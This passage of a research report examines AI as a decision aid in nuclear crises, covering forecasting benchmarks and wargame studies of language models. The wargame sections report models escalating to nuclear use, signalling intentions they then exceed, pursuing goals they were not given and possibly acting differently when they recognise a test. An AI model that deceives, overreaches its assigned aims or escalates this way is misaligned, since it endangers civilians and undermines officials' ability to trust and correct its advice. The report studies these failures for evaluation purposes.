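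### Arguing against an apparent attack

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, had earlier proposed using AI to counter fear. He distinguishes two kinds of stress. One comes from too much information and too little time, and automated warning systems already reduce it. The other is the fear of killing vast numbers of people by mistake, which faster processing does little to relieve. Sankaran wants an algorithm that could produce arguments that no attack is happening when everyone fears one. It would use more than the technical data, and its developers would train it on past false alarms.

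One of Sankaran's examples is Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that simulated nuclear war, some Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Perroots recommended against raising American readiness. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision" and found that the officers in charge had acted on instinct. Sankaran's algorithm could have given them reasons, for instance that the Soviet alert had begun after the NATO exercise and might be a reaction to it.

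The training plan is flawed because every past alarm of a nuclear missile attack was false, so a program trained only on those cases would classify every alarm as false. Developers would have to add simulated attacks, which would bring the weaknesses of simulated data.

A program built to argue that an apparent attack is not real would do so whether or not the attack was real, so by Bayes' rule its objection alone would not change the odds. Specific facts in its argument, such as the date of an exercise or the small number of missiles on the screen, could still be valuable if an officer can check them. The tool would then work as a devil's advocate, and its display should make clear that it is not another sensor.

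### Mapping escalation instead of predicting it

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published in 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, the researcher Leo Keay argues that AI would be more useful for mapping many plausible routes to escalation, with the losses and risks of each, than for forecasting who will use nuclear weapons. He considers such forecasting the wrong test for AI.

Keay gives a language model a set of documents on doctrine, past crises and war games, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint at each step. He then runs each scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions. The scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war in 2035 between the United States and both China and Russia. In the simulations, first nuclear use tends to come when a side is about to lose the regional war, before its survival as a state is in question. Keay reports a similar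 pattern in his tabletop exercises with people.

How often an outcome occurs in the runs depends on the model, the documents and the instructions, so it doesn't measure how likely that outcome is in the world. If half the runs end in a stalemate, that does not mean a real war has a 50% chance of ending in one. But a planner can still use the runs to find a possible route to an outcome and ask which assumption produces it.

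In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) also wants AI to help planners understand escalation pathways, though in his example it predicts how an adversary would respond. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, imagines the United States destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. His hypothetical model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2% of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several.

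Those figures imply a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could check whether the true figure was 3% or 40%, because no nuclear-armed state has ever destroyed another's naval base. An unverifiable number can also encourage the illusion of control. Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop worried that a low predicted chance of conflict would tempt leaders to take more risks. A map of pathways poses some of the same danger, since a planner can use it to look for a nuclear strike that seems safe as well as to avoid nuclear war.

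### A reconstruction: Washington, 27 October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis shows what a tool of this kind might do. The following hypothetical reconstruction uses only explanations that President Kennedy's advisers raised or could have raised with the information they had.

By late afternoon on Saturday 27 October, the advisers had two letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The first, a long and emotional private letter that arrived on Friday evening, hinted that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Moscow broadcast the second, more formal letter on Saturday morning, and it also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Soviet ships carrying weapons had turned back before reaching the American blockade. But work on the missile sites continued, and the Central Intelligence Agency judged that five of the six medium-range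 sites were fully operational. A missile had also just shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that fits | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev wants a settlement and is raising his price | Both letters propose a deal; the ships turned back; an American columnist had suggested a trade involving Turkey two days earlier | He accepts the terms of the first letter, perhaps with a private promise about Turkey |
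| Hardliners have overruled him | The second letter is more formal and demands more | Later messages keep the formal tone and reject the first terms |
| Moscow is playing for time | Work on the sites continues; new terms cause delay | Replies are slow and the terms change again |
| Moscow has decided to escalate | A missile shot down the U-2 | Soviet forces fire on more aircraft or raise their alert elsewhere |
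| Officers in Cuba fired without Moscow's approval | Earlier U-2 flights had met no missiles; the attack undercut Khrushchev's own offer | The missile crews stop firing once Moscow learns what happened |

If officers in Cuba fired on their own initiative, the loss of the aircraft says almost nothing about Khrushchev's intentions, and the case that Moscow had decided to escalate loses its main evidence. Listing the explanations side by side makes it easy to see that this case depends on who decided to fire. Leaders in a tense meeting who had just learned of a pilot's death might miss that.

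The table also helps in choosing a response. Offering Khrushchev the terms of his first letter would soon show whether he wanted a settlement, and would lose perhaps a day if he did not. An air strike, which the military chiefs wanted by Monday, would have ended the chance to find out. Kennedy offered the terms that evening, while his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday.

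During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy had an adviser who knew Khrushchev, the former ambassador to Moscow Llewellyn Thompson. Thompson told him that Khrushchev might settle for a promise not to invade Cuba, because he could then say that he had saved it. An AI tool would help most where a government has no such adviser or does not listen to the one it has.

Any tool would have lacked facts that nobody in Washington knew. American aircraft had photographed a launcher in Cuba that could fire nuclear rockets, so a program could have listed battlefield nuclear weapons as a possibility. But it could not have established that Soviet forces had roughly 100 tactical nuclear warheads on the island, or that the officers who shot down the U-2 had acted without Moscow's approval.

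The available records could also have misled it. In September 1962, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because doing so would break with past Soviet practice. A program trained on past Soviet behaviour might well have agreed. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* warns that an AI trained on the prevailing ideas of the Cold War might have launched nuclear weapons if it had been trusted with the decision. An AI adviser trained on the same ideas would not launch weapons, but it could leave the right explanation off its list.

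Running a current model on the evidence from that Saturday would not be a fair test, because its training data includes how the crisis ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome fails to reproduce real ignorance.

### How well AI forecasts political events

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. They often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

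Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The main experiment on AI-assisted forecasting used a model that is now several generations old. Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some had an assistant instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records. Others had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no numerical forecasts.

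Oddly, a deliberately bad adviser also helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate the reason for the gain. People may have benefited from the information in the answers or from having to argue with the adviser.

Most later results compare people with AI working alone. In 2025 *AIA Forecaster* reported an AI system that scored 0.108 on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, which was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus, expressed scepticism because the researchers had tested their system on questions whose answers were already known, and some search results had leaked later information.

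Evidence from live questions is now much stronger. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference in performance between several AI systems and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

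Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In four rounds from 2024 to mid-2025, the AI team trailed by about 9 to 20 points a question. The gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close. He also discloses there that he works with an AI forecasting company.

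These results make it hard to argue that AI cannot assess political events. They are less informative about a nuclear crisis, where the important questions are conditional, such as how Moscow would respond if the United States bombed a missile site. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still need to test. Half of ForecastBench's questions also come from regularly updated data series, such as economic statistics, and forecasting these is different from predicting what an adversary will do when it is trying to hide its plans.

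Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of nuclear use in a crisis, another gives 0.01%, and no nuclear weapon is used. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, although one estimate is 100 times the other. A system could therefore match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and still be badly wrong about the risk of nuclear use.

Models may also anchor on their earlier judgments. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a 2025 study called EvolveCast, in which models changed their forecasts too little and too inconsistently when given new evidence. Newer models may do better, but a model that advises leaders in a crisis that changes by the hour needs to be tested specifically for this.

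### When a possibility becomes an expectation

Johnson makes the main objection to all these uses. He distinguishes forecasting, which estimates what is likely, from foresight, which explores what could happen so that leaders are ready for surprises. He argues that generative AI blurs the two because it produces imagined futures that are detailed, vivid and often labelled with a probability. Leaders who repeatedly see the same unlikely scenario for nuclear war may begin to plan for it, and may take an ambiguous move by the adversary as proof that the scenario has begun.

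He illustrates this with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system reports an 82% probability that China will strike Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that the Chinese activity could be a drill, but the admiral in charge raises the alert level and disperses aircraft. These steps lead China's system to estimate a 91% chance of an American attack, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system then raises its estimate to 95%.

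The story is invented, and Johnson wrote his scenarios with the help of language models, so it is not evidence that this would happen. But it does illustrate a specific error, because the rise from 82% to 95% comes from counting China's reaction to the American alert as further proof of China's original plan. A system designed around Holmes and Wheeler's idea would check whether American actions had caused the mobilisation, and would give it less weight as evidence of that plan.

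AI could also make a group of advisers think more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the risk that many people will privately consult the same authoritative source. Their errors would then be correlated, as sensors' errors can be, so combining their forecasts would help less. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and did not consistently find it, but their participants were answering ordinary questions, not advising a president under time pressure.

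Keay answers the wider objection by arguing that leaders without AI rely on even narrower evidence: a handful of past crises and a limited number of war games. Johnson accepts that the harm is not inevitable and that AI could support restraint in the right conditions. In another article, *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, he suggests that the result depends partly on the leader, because flexible people who think in probabilities will use the same advice differently from people committed to one doctrine.

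Johnson also cites a 2024 war game about Taiwan in which leaders delayed decisions so that they could examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. He considers the delay dangerous because commanders need speed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable at which one panellist argued nearly the opposite, that slow diplomatic and human channels can help to calm a crisis. The panellist's argument is more persuasive when no missile is in flight. The roundtable's participants nevertheless rated decision support among the riskiest uses of AI in nuclear systems.

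Designers can reduce the narrowing by having the tool present rival explanations with the evidence against each, and omit any probability that nobody could check. Advisers can also write down their own views before they see the tool's output. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that discussion between different models improves accuracy, while discussion between copies of one model does not, and that giving each model different evidence prevents herding. An agency could therefore run several different models on separate parts of the file and show officials where the models disagree.

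Researchers could test whether this is enough by giving officials the same crisis file and randomly assigning each to receive a single forecast, a list of rival explanations or no AI help. They could then record how many explanations each official considered and who changed their mind. The European Leadership Network's simulation already has the fixed scenario this experiment would need.

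## Testing what language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

A language model that forecasts well could still be an unsafe adviser, because the same estimate of an adversary's plans can support a warning, a concession or an attack. To test which of these a model would recommend, researchers put it in a wargame, an exercise in which players act for governments in an invented crisis. Governments have long used wargames with human players because planners have no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to study.

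### How a test works

The researcher writes a scenario that describes the states, their forces and the dispute. The model is given a role, such as a head of government or an adviser to one, an account of events so far and often a goal. It then chooses from a menu of actions, which may range from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and usually has to write out its reasoning. In a game with several turns, a program or another model works out the consequences before the next turn begins. Many researchers rate each action's severity with a number and combine the numbers into an escalation score. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researcher has to run the exercise repeatedly.

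*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. One language model played all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 days. Each day, a nation could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which included trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The prompt told the model that its actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

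All five models in the study escalated to some degree, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Most escalated even when the simulation began without an incident. The simulated nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. In each simulation the same model played every nation, which may have contributed to this, since a model that tends to answer one military build-up with another would keep responding to its own build-ups.

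Of the five models tested, GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. The other four were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. All five date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment's method is now more useful than its results.

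### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

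Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match. The models could choose from 30 actions: eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting position, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional measures, and ten nuclear ones. The nuclear actions ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranked the actions on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

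The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities earned its full value only once either side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which meant strikes on military targets. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

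Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. At a 10% risk, ten nuclear actions would produce at least one accident about 65% of the time. In the actual games, 86% had at least one.

### What the 95% figure counts

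Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 95% of games. It also reports that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, which Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives as 20 games out of 21. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither went beyond signalling.

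King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to signalling in its headline and to tactical use in a quotation from Payne. It also says tactical use was less common than threats. The table shows that this is true of individual players, although at least one of the two players reached tactical use in nearly every game.

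| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Some press reports blurred these distinctions. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* began by stating that the models had launched strikes in 95% of scenarios. It also attributed Gemini's 79% rate of tactical use to GPT-5.2.

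Even when read correctly, the 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts any action ranked at 450 or higher as tactical use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats and preparations to attack cities. Payne reports three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games, the games should not count toward the 95%.

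Two of the three strategic nuclear wars resulted from simulated accidents, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. In the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this part of the design through its ironic title. The two-to-one ratio depends on an accident rate that Payne chose, so it does not measure the risk of real accidents. Accidents in the simulation could only make an action more severe, whereas in a real crisis a failed message or a delayed order can sometimes prevent an attack.

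### Deception, threats and deadlines

Payne recorded both signals and actions, so deception can be measured. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but once a game turned nuclear they were usually more severe than it had announced. Models chose their signals and actions separately, which invited bluffing, but Claude was not instructed to be deceptive only when the stakes were high.

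The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent backed down on the next turn after only 27% of them. After actions at the level of tactical nuclear use, the opponent de-escalated in 4 of the 28 cases in which the game continued. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. This is alarming in an adviser, because the Cuban missile crisis ended partly through a concession over the missiles in Turkey. But the rules gave territory to the side that took the more severe action, so a concession usually meant losing ground, and players got no credit for the lives a concession would have saved.

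Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn and justified a nuclear strike by saying that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its opponents had learned to predict restraint. In another game, Claude was close to victory when it interpreted GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won.

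A test without time pressure could therefore make a model look safer than it is. The size of the effect is uncertain because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadline scenarios were also more extreme. In one, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched nuclear weapons in that game was following the scenario's recommendation.

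The models' written reasoning is also weaker evidence than it seems. Payne had the models write it before they chose an action, and it often fits what they did. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its opponents were exploiting its restraint, then kept showing restraint. An official who reads a sound analysis from a model can't assume that the recommendation follows from it.

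### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used many single questions instead of a long game. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, 25 whether to join an arms control agreement, 25 how forcefully to oppose another state's nuclear programme, and 25 whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

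In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Random choice would have given 40%. Nearly all the nuclear answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear force in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

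A low rate of nuclear use per decision can add up over a long game. If two players made 20 decisions each, and each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one player would use a nuclear weapon in about 55% of games. Similar behaviour can therefore look very different depending on whether a study counts games, as Payne does, or answers, as Jensen and colleagues do.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Five identical answers is a strict test, since a model that gave its preferred answer 85% of the time would pass it only about 44% of the time. It is more worrying that, for 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that another attempt might have produced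 different advice. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The country in the scenario affected the models' advice more than added pressure did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might reflect them. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The added pressure came from sentences warning that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. It had a significant effect on only three models, and the largest effect was 8.3 percentage points, for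 DeepSeek.

A model's behaviour in one area of nuclear policy was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its crisis answers, more than any other model, but refused to cooperate in 69% of its arms control answers. In scenarios about whether to build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. A government that wanted help with both crises and negotiations would need to test a model separately for each.

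### When only the language changes

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) isolates the effect of one part of the prompt. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a ten-round contest with Beta over a scarce resource. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so every model faced the same history. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and it had already armed them. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game at once, and Beta could not retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or morality.

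The versions of the prompt differed in whether Alpha was losing, tied or winning, and in whether the text was in English, Japanese, French or Portuguese. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table gives the percentage of answers that recommended a launch for five of the nine models, first for the English prompts and then for the Japanese ones.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are tied | Alpha is winning |
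|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

Japanese made the three Claude models much more restrained, and it did the same for Gemini Pro 3.1 when Alpha was winning. The other five models recommended a launch in most cases in every language. French had no consistent effect. When Alpha was winning, it cut Sonnet's launch recommendations from 40% to none but raised Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%.

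Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. When the prompt was in English and Alpha was winning, Sonnet recommended a launch 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% of the time when reasoning in Japanese. Since the prompt was otherwise the same, a poor translation can't explain the difference. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to their victims. In Japanese, Sonnet's reasoning often mentioned moral costs or civilian deaths that the prompt had left out. When its English answers used such language, it recommended a launch in 1 of 13 cases, compared with 11 of 17 when they did not. This does not show that the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

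In the same experiment, Sonnet recommended destroying a defenceless country in 40% of the original English answers, and in 93% when the prompt also told it to do all its analysis in English. The added instruction contained no information about the crisis. Because a software engineer might add such an instruction for convenience, this result is at least as important as the previous one for anyone designing an adviser.

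### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If small changes to a prompt can increase escalation, others should reduce it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this by repeating part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They used only the version without an opening incident and ran the game ten times for each change. Their score counts an action such as opening peace talks as −2 and a nuclear attack as 60, so 30 such peaceful actions offset one nuclear attack.

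One change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The others added about 50 words or fewer to a prompt of roughly 1,800 words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Less than one point lower | 8% |
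| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a hostile response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to write out strategies for de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks fell to zero, though there had been only about six across all ten unmodified games. Asking the model to think about restraint worked much better than giving it a summary of the research. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users with no technical training can make these changes at no cost.

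The experiment shows that escalation in these games is easy to influence, but not that the advice improved. The score cannot distinguish sensible restraint from a failure to respond to a real threat, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the nations achieved their goals. A low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good. If 50 words can make a model more cautious, an official who favours an attack could presumably use an equally short text to make it less cautious.

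### Comparison with human players

None of the 2026 experiments put the same questions to people, so the best comparison is an older study. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of six people playing the same game. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. In the first move, players decided how an American naval force could use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had killed members of a Chinese maritime militia by mistake, and players planned what to do next.

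The models chose many of the actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. Payne later summarised the study by Lamparth and colleagues as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but its results were more mixed.

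The simulated teams were poor substitutes for real ones. Their discussions maintained what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and the results did not change significantly even when the researchers described every player as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. Governments should therefore be wary of asking one model to act out a debate among advisers or to play a particular foreign leader, at least until someone repeats the test with current models.

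Human players also use nuclear weapons in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a nuclear exchange that devastated the simulated world. The shock helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war. Without human results from the same scenario, a high rate of nuclear use by AI players doesn't show that a model is more dangerous than the officials it would advise.

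### Is the escalation in the model or in the game?

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of Payne's games, and recommended a launch in at least 93% of its answers in every version of Touchent's test. These percentages measure different things, but they differ too much for any one of them to represent the model's general tendency to use nuclear weapons. Touchent's prompt required a victory and ruled out retaliation, and Payne's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, while Jensen and colleagues did not give the model a contest to win.

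An informal test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also suggests that escalation depends on the goal the AI is given. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. Nuclear war followed only in the third, when one side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves made their results differ from Payne's.

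The goal alone can't explain the launches. When Alpha was winning in Touchent's test, several models launched almost every time, even though Alpha could have secured victory with a conventional move. In one such answer, Sonnet acknowledged that Alpha had already won on points, then treated its task as maximising control, a goal it had not been given. Models also differed widely on identical prompts, so training must matter too.

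Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest how training could produce this behaviour. The public literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the training texts and rerunning the games.

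League and Dawson propose a cheaper experiment that could settle part of the disagreement. It would run one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the model is assigned goals or chooses its own, and whether it picks moves from a menu or comes up with them freely.

Making models choose from a menu of options seems to preserve the general direction of their advice but leave out the conditions and private messages on which a real settlement might depend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms control answers, where they proposed cooperation with conditions each time. The models suggested 40 alternatives across all four areas, and only one included a nuclear element. At least one of two reviewers could match 28 of the 40 to the option that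 the model had usually chosen earlier.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The high launch rates therefore come from models that had been told nothing real was at stake. An adviser connected to live intelligence might be more cautious, or it might refuse to help when officials were relying on it. Hiding the simulation, as Rivera and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because a capable model can probably recognise an invented country.

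Newer models may do better than those tested in these experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since, and results from 2023 are weak evidence of how they would perform. But some weaknesses have lasted across generations. Rivera and colleagues reported unpredictable choices in the models of 2023, and Jensen and colleagues found inconsistent choices in models that were among the best available in early 2026. A government would need to test the exact version it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents, and test it again after every update.

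Panda and Reddie's broader objection is that games between AI players provide evidence about AI models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are right that AI players can't replace human players for studying human behavior. But a government judging an AI adviser needs evidence about the model. Most of these tests provide limited evidence about advice because they make the model a player. A player's choice takes effect immediately, while an official can question or reject an adviser's recommendation. An adviser can also do harm without recommending force, for instance by leaving out an option or sounding too certain, and an escalation score would not measure that harm.

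### What a test of an adviser should measure

A useful test would first measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Since forecasts of nuclear use are hard to score, researchers could ask about smaller events that often occur, such as whether a government will call up reserves or keep to a ceasefire. They could also invent crises, decide beforehand what the adversary intends, give the model only part of the evidence, and compare its estimates with those intentions. If they used a real past crisis, the model could rely on memory, as in the Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board.

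A stability test should check that a model's advice stays the same when the order of the options, the language or an irrelevant instruction changes, and that it changes when an important fact does, such as whether radar has confirmed a launch. A model that gives the same answer whether or not the launch is confirmed is stable but useless. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every prompt, shuffling the options and varying the country, and they accept that nobody has established how much inconsistency is tolerable. For nuclear decisions, the most important measure is how often the advice switches between nuclear and non-nuclear options when nothing relevant has changed. In Jensen and colleagues' test, this happened for about one prompt in four.

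The final measure is how well people decide with the tool, compared with similar people without it. Researchers have begun to test people who receive AI advice, though seldom in nuclear scenarios. The scenarios would have to include real attacks as well as false alarms, and adversaries who exploit concessions as well as some who want a settlement. Otherwise, a tool that always advised waiting would get a perfect score. Researchers should also make the tool give bad advice in some runs and count how many officials notice.

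## Keeping the person's judgement effective

An officer who must approve a machine's warning adds safety only by rejecting it when it is wrong. The machine is in effect making the decision if the officer always agrees, and is useless if the officer never does. The aim is for a person with AI advice to decide better than the person or the machine would alone. Whether people achieve this in experiments depends on who they are, what they can check and whether they ever find out that they were wrong.

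### Trusting too much and too little

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgement. Distrusting an unreliable machine is sensible, so diagnosing either fault requires knowing how accurate the machine is.

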